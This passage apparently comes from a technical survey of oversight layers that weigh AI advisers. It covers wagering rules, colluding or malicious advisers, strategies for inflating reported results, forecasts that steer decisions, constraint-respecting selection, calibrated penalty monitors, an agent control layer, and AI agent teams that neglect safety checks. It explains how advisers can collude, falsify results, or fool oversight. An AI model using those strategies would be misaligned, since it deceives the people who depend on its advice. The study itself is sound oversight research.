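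If a model expects to beat the baseline by an amount a, its expected payment from a wager w is w × a − c × w², which is highest at w = a/(2c). With c = 0.5, a model that expects an advantage of 0.1 wagers 0.1, and one that expects to do worse than the baseline wagers nothing. Older wagering mechanisms lead a model to wager either nothing or the maximum, so the resulting weights are crude.

Luo and colleagues offer two baselines. The first, the weighted average of the other models' scores, lets a model profit from their disagreement without any information about the outcome. If two others report 0.2 and 0.8 with equal wagers, their average squared loss is 0.34 whatever the outcome, and a model that reports 0.5 loses only 0.25. The second is the score of the others' averaged forecast. That average is 0.5 here, so the certain profit disappears. But under this baseline, a model's expected payment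 can rise when another model's forecast improves, which cannot happen under the first.

The layer may have to pay out more than it collects. If scores range from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at most 1/(4c) per question, or 0.5 when c is 0.5, however many models take part. A higher c lowers the limit but also shrinks the wagers.

The experiments used four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and two medical models, Aloe and BioMistral. They covered five sets of questions, including medical and general-knowledge tests. The models stayed fixed, but each had a small added network that read the model's internal state and learned from past payments how much to wager. In one test, 4, 8 or 12 copies of Aloe answered medical research questions, and only one copy, chosen at random each time, was given the relevant abstract.

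Another set, BayesX, contained artificial forecasting problems in which extra information often made a well-informed model less certain. A layer that weighted models by their confidence would tend to favour a less-informed one.

WALLA predicted about as well as centralised methods, including one that learned its weights from all the models' internal states. This is good evidence that models don't need to share private information to learn when they have an advantage. The models had no way to change their forecasts to earn payments, so the result is not evidence about misreporting.

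The wagers are also unreliable if the model's owner cares about anything besides payments. Suppose B's vendor values influence at 0.05 per unit wagered, on top of the payment. With c = 0.5, B will then wager 0.03 even if it expects to do 0.02 worse than the baseline.

### Advisers that want the layer to fail

An adviser that wants influence will usually give good advice if that is the best way to gain influence. A malicious adviser wants influence only so that it can make the layer do badly. Proper scoring rules do not make a malicious adviser honest, because it is willing to accept a high loss when the layer is relying on its advice.

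Suppose A loses 0.3 every hour and B is malicious but always knows the best plan. B gives perfect advice for 500 hours and the worst possible advice for the next 500. If the desk runs Hedge with η = 0.1, it loses about 7 in the first half and 300 in the second. This total of 307 is only 7 more than it would have lost by following A throughout, so its regret is small. B could gain weight only by helping the desk, and this help nearly cancels the later damage.

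The desk may still be unable to afford its losses in the second half. In the first 200 hours after B turns, the desk loses 197, or about $9.8 million, compared with $3 million if it had followed A. B remains the more likely choice for 214 hours. Fixed Share with α = 0.01 cuts this to 14 hours, because A keeps about a quarter of the weight while B advises well. But the desk then follows A in about a quarter of those earlier hours and loses some of the benefit of B's good advice.

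Under WALLA, a malicious adviser can gain influence on the first question, without a track record, by making a large wager. If two honest models wager 0.1 each and a malicious one wagers 1.8, the malicious one gets 90% of the weight. With c = 0.5, it can lose at most 3.4, which may be small compared with the damage it can do. A layer that uses wagers as weights must therefore cap them low enough that no single adviser can outweigh the rest.

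## What can be proved when advisers affect the results they are judged by

A scoring rule rewards honest advice only if the results are a fair test of it. So far the results have come from meters and market prices that no adviser could alter. But an adviser may be able to keep part of the value its plans create, pay to make its results look better, or steer the desk towards decisions whose outcomes are easy to predict.

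### Keeping part of the value

Suppose A's plans could save the desk $50,000 an hour compared with its standing order, and B's could save $40,000. Either vendor can keep some of this money, for example by routing purchases through its own dealer at a markup. The desk sees only the saving that reaches it.

*Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) models this situation. In each round, the layer follows one adviser, whose advice produces a value v between 0 and 1. The adviser passes on an amount x and keeps v − x, and the layer observes only x. The other advisers earn nothing in that round. If $50,000 counts as 1, A's advice is worth 1 a round and B's is worth 0.8.

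If the vendors compete, A's vendor passes on slightly more than 0.8. The desk then follows A nearly all the time, A's vendor keeps almost 0.2 a round, and B's vendor earns nothing. If neither vendor passes on anything, a desk that runs EXP3 sees no difference between the two systems and follows each about half the time. A's vendor then averages 0.5 a round and B's 0.4, so both do better than under competition. The desk gets nothing, but its regret is still zero, because regret compares what the desk received only with what it could have received from the amounts the vendors passed on.

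### How the collusion holds together

Collusion is easiest when each vendor can see what the other passes on. Suppose both systems are worth 1 per decision, and each vendor passes on nothing until the other passes on something, then passes on everything. If one vendor breaks this arrangement, its rival starts passing on its full value, so a low-regret layer will soon stop choosing the first vendor unless that vendor also passes on nearly everything. Braverman and colleagues prove that a vendor gains at most the layer's regret bound plus 1 by breaking the arrangement. For EXP3 with two advisers over a year of hourly decisions, that is 157, compared with the 4,380 that each vendor keeps on average by colluding.

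The vendors can also collude if they see only which system the desk follows each hour. Let δ be a limit that the layer's regret over T rounds stays below with high probability. Each vendor then does the following:

1. Count how often the desk has followed each system so far.
2. If its own system has ever fallen more than 6√(Tδ) rounds behind, pass on everything from then on.
3. Otherwise, calculate how likely the desk is to follow each system this round. This requires knowing the desk's selection rule.
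4. If its own system is behind in the count and is also the less likely choice, pass on a small amount θ = √(δ/T). Otherwise, pass on nothing.

The small payments keep the desk following A and B about equally often. If the desk has followed A more often and still favours A, B's vendor offers θ and A's offers nothing, so every further hour with A adds θ to the desk's regret. A low-regret rule allows only a limited number of such hours before it switches to B.

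The threat in step 2 stops either vendor from taking more than its half. If A's vendor attracted far more business by passing on more, B's vendor would start passing on its full 0.8. A's vendor would have to match that and could keep only about 0.2 a round, less than the 0.5 it earns by sharing. As long as both follow the strategy, the desk receives at most θ a round, or about √(Tδ) in total, which becomes a negligible share of the available value as T grows.

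The vendor of a much better adviser would earn more by competing than by accepting an equal split. If A is worth 1 a round and B only 0.2, A's vendor can keep 0.8 a round by competing, but would get only 0.5 from an equal split. Braverman and colleagues also give a version in which each adviser's share of the rounds is proportional to its value. A would then get 83% of the rounds, and its vendor would earn 0.83 a round, slightly more than by competing. This version works for any two advisers. For K advisers, they prove only that an equal split holds if the best adviser's lead over the second-best is at most 1/K of its own value.

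The proof needs a long horizon. For a year of 8,760 hourly rounds, the threshold in step 2 is about 9,400 rounds even with the smallest δ that the theorem allows, so the punishment could never begin. Over a million rounds, θ is about 0.06, so the desk would get at most about $3,000 an hour, compared with $40,000 under competition. The theorem shows only that this bad equilibrium exists. Braverman and colleagues left open whether a low-regret layer might do well in some other equilibrium.

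When there are many advisers, each needs a lot of information to calculate the layer's probabilities. *Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2024) shows that advisers can collude even if each starts with only its own information and can message only a few neighbours. Under EXP3, for example, each adviser has a number that reflects its estimated past results. Before every round, the advisers repeatedly average these numbers with their neighbours', and the remaining differences shrink by a constant factor each time. Each adviser can then estimate its own probability p of being chosen, and it passes on θ × (1 − p).

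Advisers could lie in these messages, but the paper argues that they would not gain by it. A lie gains an adviser nothing if it leaves the number of times each adviser is chosen unchanged, and if it changes those numbers, it triggers the punishment, after which even the best adviser earns no more than before. A simulation with ten advisers and 500,000 rounds supports the analysis.

### Getting the second-best adviser's value

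A layer can avoid this collusion by giving up the low-regret rule. Braverman and colleagues propose a mechanism similar to a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid:

1. Follow each adviser once, and treat the amount it passes on as a claim about its average value.
2. Tell the adviser with the highest claim what the second-highest claim was. Follow it for almost all the remaining rounds, provided it passes on exactly that amount every time. If it ever fails to, stop.
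3. Follow each adviser for one round in which it may keep everything. The winner gets this round only if it never failed to pay.
4. Follow each adviser for a further u + ln(claim) rounds on average, again letting it keep everything. The constant u is large enough to make this number at least 1 for every honest claim.

The last step makes honest claims a dominant strategy, meaning that they are best for an adviser whatever the others do. An adviser worth μ that claims w gives up w in the first round and earns μ × (u + ln w) in the final ones. The derivative of its income with respect to w is −1 + μ/w, which is zero when the claim is honest (w = μ). Winning does not change this, because the winner pays the second-highest claim rather than its own.

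Suppose advisers A, B and C are worth 1, 0.8 and 0.5 an hour. Over 1,000 hours, the desk would follow A for about 988 hours at a price of 0.8 an hour and receive about 793 in total, or $39.6 million. If some advisers pass on all the value they produce, a modified version of the method guarantees the desk roughly the value of the best of those advisers or of the second-best strategic adviser, whichever is higher.

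No mechanism with dominant strategies can guarantee the second-best adviser's value plus any fixed share of the gap between the best and second-best. Suppose the second-best adviser is worth 0.5, the best is worth 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 or 1, and the desk must gain at least half of the gap in every case. An adviser worth 0.75 can always behave as if it were worth 0.625, so the desk must let it earn at least as much as it could by pretending. The same holds at each higher value. Together, these constraints would require the desk to follow the best adviser in at least 50%, 75%, 92% and 104% of rounds, respectively, and the last is impossible. The same argument works for a smaller share of the gap but needs more possible values.

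The mechanism does not protect the desk if one vendor owns both A and B. If B claimed 0.5 instead of 0.8, it would earn about $18,800 less in the final rounds but give up $15,000 less in the first. B would lose about $4,000 overall, but A would save about $14.8 million. The mechanism also fails if the advisers' quality changes, because the layer gets all its information at the start. Asking for new claims later might let the advisers collude again.

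Another difficulty is that the winner must pay the full price even in an hour when its plan saves less than that. In many settings, an adviser cannot pass on more than it received. An online shop, for example, can hide a sale from an advertiser but cannot invent one. Under this restriction, the mechanism's regret relative to the second-best value grows as T^(2/3).

*Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) reduces this to √(KT log T) for K advisers. The layer follows all the advisers in turn and drops any whose average is clearly below the best, so an adviser that keeps too much risks early elimination. The last one left must keep passing on roughly as much as the runner-up did, or the game ends and it loses its bonus. Because the threat of elimination also discourages advisers from keeping too much, the layer can pay smaller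 bonuses. Passing on everything is then a dominant strategy for every adviser.

### Inflating results within a budget

A vendor that only wants its system to be followed has no reason to withhold value. It may instead spend money to make its results look better, as a restaurant might offer free dishes to raise its ratings. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, study advisers that can change their own observed results by a limited total amount, and find that standard bandit rules still perform well.

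Suppose A's plans lose 0.3 an hour on average and B's lose 0.4, and B's vendor has $1 million, or 20 units of loss, to spend on improving B's apparent results. After the desk has followed B for n hours, the vendor can have improved B's average by at most 20/n, so it can hide the gap of 0.1 for at most 200 hours. The desk loses an average of 0.1 more in each of those hours than it would by following A, or 20 over 200 hours. The harm is therefore about equal to the vendor's budget, however long the desk operates. If the vendor spent the money on real rebates, the desk has also received $1 million and is roughly as well off as if it had followed A.

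The full proof must also allow for chance and for the bonus that UCB gives to rarely tried advisers. Let b be an inferior adviser's budget, Δ the gap between its average result and the best adviser's, and σ a measure of how much results vary. Feng and colleagues prove that UCB's regret is at most the sum, over all inferior advisers, of

max(3b, 81σ² ln T / Δ) + 1 + 3Δ.

The 3 in 3b appears because the proof divides the gap into three equal parts, one each for manipulation, chance and the bonus. A small budget does not affect the bound, because the second term in the maximum is larger. But the constants are loose. With a gap of 0.1 and losses between 0 and 1, the bound for a single rival exceeds the most the desk could lose for about the first 20,000 hours.

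Similar bounds hold for ε-greedy and for Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible average for each adviser from the layer's current beliefs and follows the adviser with the highest draw. These bounds hold however vendors time their spending. Under UCB, a vendor does best to spend its whole budget the first time the layer follows it, whatever the other vendors do. If there is a limit on how good a single result can look, the vendor does best to raise each result to that limit until the budget runs out. With one inferior adviser, the layer's regret is then at least half the budget, minus a term that grows with log T. No analysis could therefore show that UCB's regret grows more slowly than the budget.

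Simulations with three advisers and 10,000 rounds showed the same roughly linear growth. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret of the three rules. Giving the best adviser a budget too made little difference, because the layer follows that adviser so often that the budget hardly changes the adviser's average.

The guarantee holds only if nobody can make the best adviser look worse. Feng and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on attackers that can alter any adviser's results. Such an attacker can make UCB's regret grow in proportion to T with a budget that grows only with log T. If the attacker inflates B's results, the desk follows B more often and soon gathers evidence of B's true quality. Spoiling A's results has a more lasting effect because the desk then follows A less often, so the attacker needs little further manipulation to maintain the false impression.

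The budget must also be small compared with the number of rounds. This is plausible for rebates, but less so for an AI system that has found a way to falsify a meter reading or a model trained to please its grader, because producing a false result may not use up any of the budget.

### Forecasts that steer the decision

An adviser that only makes forecasts can also affect its results, because the layer acts on the forecasts. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A prediction of 90% leads to extra care, which makes the prediction far too high. The most accurate prediction is exactly 70%, which leaves these patients without extra care. It has an expected squared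 loss of 0.13, while any prediction above 70% has an expected loss of more than 0.41.

The hospital could instead ask for two predictions, one for each decision, but it can test only the prediction for the decision it takes. An honest adviser predicts a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it, so the hospital provides extra care and the adviser's expected loss is 0.16. If the adviser falsely claims that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds it and never tests that claim. The adviser is then judged only on its honest prediction of 90%, which has an expected loss of 0.09 because an outcome with a probability of 90% is easier to predict than one with a probability of 20%.

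Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with a single adviser, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that a layer takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designer doesn't have to specify how good or bad each one is. A layer could avoid the problem by sometimes choosing at random among all possible actions, but then it would occasionally have to take disastrous ones.

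### Scoring two predictors against each other

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two advisers and score each one relative to the others. With two advisers and squared loss, an adviser's score is the other's loss minus its own, calculated only for the action taken. With more advisers, the score is the average loss of the others minus the adviser's own. The scores always add up to zero.

For each action, the layer believes whichever prediction is more favourable, and it then takes the action that looks best. Suppose B is honest and the hospital uses this rule:

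| A's predicted risk without extra care | A's predicted risk with extra care | Hospital's decision | A's expected loss | B's expected loss | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (honest) | 20% (honest) | Extra care | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 90% (honest) | 95% | Extra care | 0.72 | 0.16 | −0.56 |
| 10% | 20% (honest) | No extra care | 0.73 | 0.09 | −0.64 |

Adviser A no longer gains from steering the hospital towards the more predictable outcome, because that would lower both advisers' losses equally and leave the difference unchanged. If both advisers claimed a 95% risk with extra care, the hospital would withhold it and both would score 0. But if one of them switched to the honest 20%, the hospital would provide extra care and that adviser would score 0.56, so the joint lie is not an equilibrium. It matters that the hospital believes the more favourable prediction, because otherwise one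 adviser could block a good action with a false warning that nobody would test.

Hudson proves that, if all advisers know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the layer takes its preferred action and receives honest predictions about that action. With two advisers, Freeman and colleagues' wagering rule already has this zero-sum form, since any increase in one adviser's probability of being chosen is an equal decrease in the other's.

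The uniqueness theorem shows that any symmetric rule that has this property for every set of preferences the layer might have must score an adviser by its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. The rule may also add a term that depends only on the others' predictions, which the adviser cannot influence. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build in this kind of competition deliberately.

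Predictions for actions not taken may still be wrong, because an adviser has no reason to lie about them but no strong reason to be accurate. A very large error is risky for the adviser, since a rival could make that action look attractive and gain when the layer takes it. The layer could enforce honesty by always taking an action on which the advisers disagree, but then even slight noise in a forecast would lead to an arbitrary choice. It is safer to choose at random among the actions the layer would accept if it knew the truth. This makes honest predictions strictly best for all of those actions, and the layer never has to risk a disastrous one.

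Each action also needs a precise description. If the desk asks only what would happen if it bought emergency power, the forecasts can still influence which supplier it picks. Describing every detail creates a huge number of actions, but the desk can split them into two groups, ask which group leads to the better result, and repeat. With a million possible actions, this takes about 20 comparisons.

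### Toy experiments

Hudson tested the method in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities of the outcomes. A simulated decision-maker was more likely to take actions with better predicted results. Hudson deliberately let the predicting models learn from their effect on the decision during training, so they could learn to steer it.

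Models with ordinary training became very accurate about the action taken. But their accuracy across all actions rose and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy kept rising and the decision-maker did better. These improvements occurred whether a model competed against an identical copy of itself or a slightly different version made by randomly switching off parts of the network.

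A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between slightly different versions removed this behaviour faster and more completely than training that took away the reward for steering. Competition between identical copies did no better than that training. The simulations were small, and the competitors were always versions of a single model, so the results offer little evidence about systems from rival vendors.

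### Unequal knowledge and collusion

The proof makes the strong assumption that all advisers know the true probabilities. Under squared loss, A's expected score is the square of B's error minus the square of A's error. If A knows more than B, it gains by steering the hospital towards the decision on which B is most wrong. Suppose B predicts a 50% risk without extra care and 55% with it, while the true figures are still 90% and 20%. If A is honest, the hospital provides extra care and A scores about 0.12. If A claims a 95% risk with extra care, the hospital follows B's more favourable figures and withholds extra care, and A scores 0.16. Hudson considers this less of a concern when both advisers are part of the same model.

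Collusion cannot raise the advisers' combined score, which is always zero, and it can even help the layer. With three or more advisers, a layer that averages their predictions may choose a bad action that no single honest adviser can overturn. The preprint version, *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), proves that averaging works for any number of advisers if they can form groups, because the others can then score higher as a group by correcting a dishonest one.

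However, colluding advisers may pursue a goal other than a high score. If one vendor owns both of the hospital's predictors and would profit from less use of extra care, it can have both report a 95% risk. Both still score 0, so the false prediction doesn't lower either score. Using two copies of the same model removes differences in knowledge, but also makes the predictors more likely to share such a goal.

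## Choosing under rules set from outside

An oversight layer can have low regret and still break the rules it has to follow. Hedge uses only the losses, so it doesn't account for reserve shortfalls, which the desk counts separately.

The way a layer can comply depends on the form of the rule. A ban applies to every choice, so the layer can check each plan before carrying it out. A limit on a long-run average, such as the regulator's 2% rule, applies only to the choices taken together. An override duty requires that someone can always step in and stop the system.

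### Bans checked before every choice

A ban fits easily with the earlier selection rules if the layer can tell from a plan whether it complies. Suppose the desk may not buy from certain suppliers. Each hour it can check all three plans, replace any forbidden purchase with the cheapest allowed one, and run Hedge on the corrected plans. Hedge's regret bound still holds, but regret is now measured against the system whose corrected plans perform best. A ban can also apply to an adviser, as when official hurricane forecasters vet a model before using it.

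Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, describe a program that checks what AI agents propose before a trading platform acts on it. The program compares each proposal with the agent's authority, the platform's policies and the price limits it knows. It then does one of four things:

1. Approve the proposal and carry it out unchanged.
2. Revise it so that it complies, and carry out the new version.
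3. Block it and carry out nothing.
4. Escalate it to a person or a trusted program with more authority or information.

The program also logs every proposal, check and decision. In the experiments, escalation led to an automatic correction. If the agent offered to sell for $85 and the seller's minimum was $90, the program changed the offer to $90. A filter that reads only the text of the offer could not do this, because the minimum isn't in the text.

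The researchers tested the program on a language model that sold goods to 50 difficult or dishonest simulated buyers. Some made extremely low offers, for example, and others tried to get the seller's bank details. The seller opened at $180 and had a minimum of $90, while the buyer could pay at most $120. With GPT-5.4 as the seller and no control layer, 94% of negotiations ended in a deal, but the seller took at least one unsafe action in 88% of them. Only 12% ended in a valid deal, meaning one without any violation. With the control layer, the seller took no unsafe actions, and 96% of negotiations ended in a valid deal.

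A separate run with 50 buyer profiles compared simpler controls:

| Control | Negotiations with a violation | Valid deals | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% | 3.1 |
| Rules in the prompt only | 98% | 2% | 3.0 |
| Minimum-price check only | 42% | 50% | 3.3 |
| Blocking without revision (two versions) | 0% | 60–62% | 8.4–8.5 |
| Full control layer | 0% | 94% | 3.1 |

Reminding the agent of the rules did not help. Blocking stopped every violation, but the agent then had to find an acceptable proposal by itself and often failed. The ability to revise proposals accounts for nearly all the difference between about 60% and 94%.

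The 0% figure follows largely from the design, because the program checks for the same kinds of violation that the researchers counted. No violations in 50 negotiations is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Shi and colleagues warn that indirect wording may get past checks designed for explicit violations. A buyer could also exploit the fixed correction by working out that every offer below $90 becomes $90, then pushing until it got that price. The researchers did not test this.

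Sometimes a layer has to learn which actions a rule forbids. A network operator might forbid the desk to overload a power line, but the desk may not know how much each purchase adds to the load. In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) study a layer that must comply in every round with high probability while it estimates the limit from results. If the limit is linear, as when the load is a weighted sum of the purchases, their algorithm's regret against the best safe action grows as √T. They also prove that regret must depend on how hard it is to learn while staying safe.

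### Limits on the long-run average

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that, even with two options and one long-run limit, a layer sometimes cannot do as well as the best fixed choice, or fixed mix of choices, that would have kept to the limit.

In a version of their example adapted to a desk, reserves are allowed to fall short in at most half of all hours, and the desk must choose a system before it knows whether the hour will be calm or difficult.

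| | Calm hour | Difficult hour |
|---|---|---|
| Follow A | Gain 1, reserves hold | Gain 1, reserves fall short |
| Follow B | Gain 0, reserves hold | Lose 1, reserves hold |

Say the first 400 hours are difficult. To stay within the limit, the desk follows A in half of them and B in the other half, for a net gain of 0. The next 400 hours are calm, so the desk follows A and gains 400. In hindsight, it could have followed A in all 800 hours and gained 800, and reserves would have fallen short in exactly half of them, as the rule allows. But that strategy would have had a shortfall in each of the first 400 hours, and the desk could not have known then that calm hours would follow.

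Mannor and colleagues' proof covers every possible strategy. The adversary sends difficult hours until the desk has followed A in at most 3/4 of all hours so far, then sends calm hours until half of all hours have been calm, and repeats this forever. If the desk never reduces its use of A enough, the difficult hours never stop and the desk breaks the limit. Otherwise, at the end of each cycle the desk has followed A at most 7/8 of the time, so its average gain is at most 7/8, whereas always following A would have gained 1.

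Let q be the share of difficult hours. The best gain in hindsight is 1 an hour while q is at most ½, and it then falls to 0 as q rises to 1. Mannor and colleagues also prove that a layer can always attain the convex hull of this function, which is the highest convex function that never exceeds it. When there is only one limit, no higher target is attainable. Here the hull is the straight line 1 − q, so a desk that faces difficult hours half the time can count on only 0.5 an hour, which is what it gained in the 800-hour example.

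The problem arises because a plan's effect on reserves depends on conditions that the desk learns too late. If each plan used the same known amount of the allowance under all conditions, the best gain in hindsight would already be a convex function of q, so the desk could attain it.

Later researchers changed either the comparison or the assumptions. In *Cautious regret minimization*, Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019) compare the layer only with choices that stay within the budget over every stretch of K rounds. With K = 24, always following A would not qualify, because reserves would fall short in each of the first 400 hours. Other researchers assume that chance, rather than an adversary, determines how much of the budget each choice uses. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) reports only one earlier exception to this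 assumption in its field, and notes that real environments usually change over time.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

A layer can also drop any guarantee about how it compares with the best adviser and guarantee only that it keeps to the limit. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proposes a method that does this, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), which adjusts how heavily it penalises plans that its evaluators rate differently from the fallback action.

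A plan's penalty is the sum, over all evaluators, of the absolute difference between its score and the fallback's score. The program then chooses the option with the highest value of

the plan's own value − λ × penalty,

where λ is the weight of the penalty. For the desk, the fallback is the standing order, and a plan's value could be its expected saving compared with that order. With three evaluators, one hour might look like this:

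| Option | Value | Evaluators' scores | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing order | 0 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0 |
| A's plan | 0.2 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B's plan | 0.3 | 0.4, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.6 |

The program chooses B's plan if λ is below 0.2, A's plan if λ is between 0.2 and 2, and the standing order if λ is 2 or more. It also penalizes a plan that the evaluators consider safer than the standing order, because the penalty depends only on the size of the difference.

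After each hour, the program replaces λ with

λ + η(loss − α).

Here the loss is 1 if reserves fell short and 0 if they held, α is the target rate of 0.02, and η sets the step size. With η = 0.1, a shortfall raises λ by 0.098 and an hour without one lowers it by 0.002, so 49 such hours offset one shortfall. If shortfalls occur more than once in 50 hours on average, λ rises and the program moves to safer plans.

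Let λ₀ be the starting weight and λ̄ the weight at which the program always chooses the fallback. Over n hours, the number of shortfalls is at most

αn + (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1.

Adding up the updates shows that the number of shortfalls equals αn + (final λ − λ₀)/η. Also, λ never exceeds λ̄ + η, because whenever λ is at or above λ̄, the program chooses the fallback, no shortfall occurs, and λ falls. These two facts bound the number of shortfalls for any sequence of hours, even one that an adversary chooses.

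If λ̄ is 2 and the desk starts at λ₀ = 0, it may have up to 196 shortfalls in a year, 21 more than the regulator allows. Starting at 2.1 removes this excess, but the desk then has to follow the standing order for about the first 50 hours. The desk will seldom know λ̄ exactly, and if it cautiously started at 3, it would have to follow the standing order for about 500 hours.

The guarantee assumes that the fallback never causes a shortfall and that the evaluators detect some difference between a risky plan and the fallback. If B's plan saves 0.3 and has a penalty of only 0.01, the program chooses it over the standing order until λ reaches 30. A desk that starts at 0 could then have about 300 shortfalls beyond its target. The guarantee does not cover cost, and a program that always followed the standing order would also meet the 2% rule.

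The researchers first tested CCO on 300 software problems from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, each with a different amount of effort. For about half the problems, the most thorough patch contained a planted security flaw. The lowest-effort patch was the fallback. Ten evaluators running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project.

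| Rule | Chosen patches with a flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| CCO, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| CCO, target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| CCO, target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The flaw rates are close to their targets, as the theory predicts. But a layer without evaluators could have done almost as well. Suppose it had picked the most thorough patch for a random 9% of problems and the fallback for the rest. On average, 5% of its choices would have contained a flaw, and it would have solved about 13.5% of problems, or two fewer out of 300 than CCO. The test is therefore good evidence that CCO controls the rate of violations, but weak evidence that these evaluators could tell flawed patches from sound ones.

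CCO also stayed close to its target when conditions changed suddenly. For 100 problems, the researchers raised the share of thorough patches with a flaw from 20% to 80%. With a target of 5%, CCO let through 6.1% in that period. A majority vote among the evaluators let through 18.2%, although its threshold also adjusted to past results.

The second test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or doing harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played two of the games, ten times each for 100 steps, with five evaluators running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The games have no "do nothing" option, so the fallback was the available action with the fewest violations. Only violations beyond that minimum counted.

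| Rule | Violations in *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Violations in *Pendragon Rising* |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 21.5% | 30.0% |
| CCO, target 15% | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| CCO, target 10% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| CCO, target 5% | 6.2% | 6.1% |

The rates slightly above 5% are consistent with the bound, because λ started at 0 and had only 100 steps to adjust. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the player earned about the same reward with a 15% target as with no control, but in *Pendragon Rising*, a 10% target reduced its reward by about a quarter.

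### Keeping someone able to override

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to decide "in any particular situation, not to use the high-risk AI system", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. They must also be able to override or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state. If the desk stopped its system halfway through a purchase, the utility could be short of power, so a stop button would have to switch to the standing order. The article also requires providers to help overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on a system's output, especially when it makes recommendations.

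Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. The duties for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. The definition excludes systems used only to improve performance or efficiency. Article 14 might therefore cover an adviser that sets reserves to prevent blackouts but not one that only looks for cheaper power.

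The ability to step in is of little use if nobody considers it their job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found this problem in teams of AI agents. In one test, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend at most $1,000 per patient. The test included 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. No program could meet both goals, because catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of those 28, which alone brought the average cost to $1,445.

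The study compared a single agent doing all the work with a team in which a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but at most about 5 for the two weakest models.

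The teams tested the complete program less often, so they noticed fewer missed cases. When they did notice a problem, they were less likely to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, and tried several remedies. Two of them helped:

- The manager named one coding agent as safety lead. This agent had to make sure that the complete program met the safety goal, and could change any file.
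- The manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and gave it to every agent.

A regression across all five models estimated how much each change raised the share of sepsis cases caught, and how much of the gain came from more testing, noticing and fixing:

| Change to the team | Gain in cases caught | Share of gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
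|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 points | 62% |
| One agent instead of a team | 24 points | 84% |

The specification seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work without making them check the whole. The most reliable remedy was combining the specification with a safety lead. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not solve the problem, nor did having agents review each other's work or refer concerns to the manager.

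In a second test, agents had to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other models. An operator therefore cannot predict how safely a team will behave from the model's capability or its results on another task. With both a safety lead and a specification, teams from four of the five models came within a few points of the single agent. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap than in the first test, and it was a consistent factor only for Opus 4.7.

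Srinivasan and colleagues measured success by how closely a team matched a single agent, rather than by whether it reached the 95% goal. A team that catches more cases also usually spends more, so the two goals conflict. All the models came from Anthropic. An AI safety lead would not satisfy Article 14, which requires oversight by people. A utility could still give one person on each shift the same duty and authority, though the study did not test human overseers.

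### When the measure is wrong or late

CCO can react only to shortfalls that somebody reports. If reports arrive up to D hours late, the bound on the number of shortfalls rises by D, because every hour before the first report could have a shortfall. A one-day delay adds 24 possible shortfalls, and a 30-day delay adds 720, about four times the year's allowance. The desk could remove the excess by starting with a higher λ, but it would then have to follow the standing order for about seven weeks if the delay is one day, or more than four years if it is 30 days.

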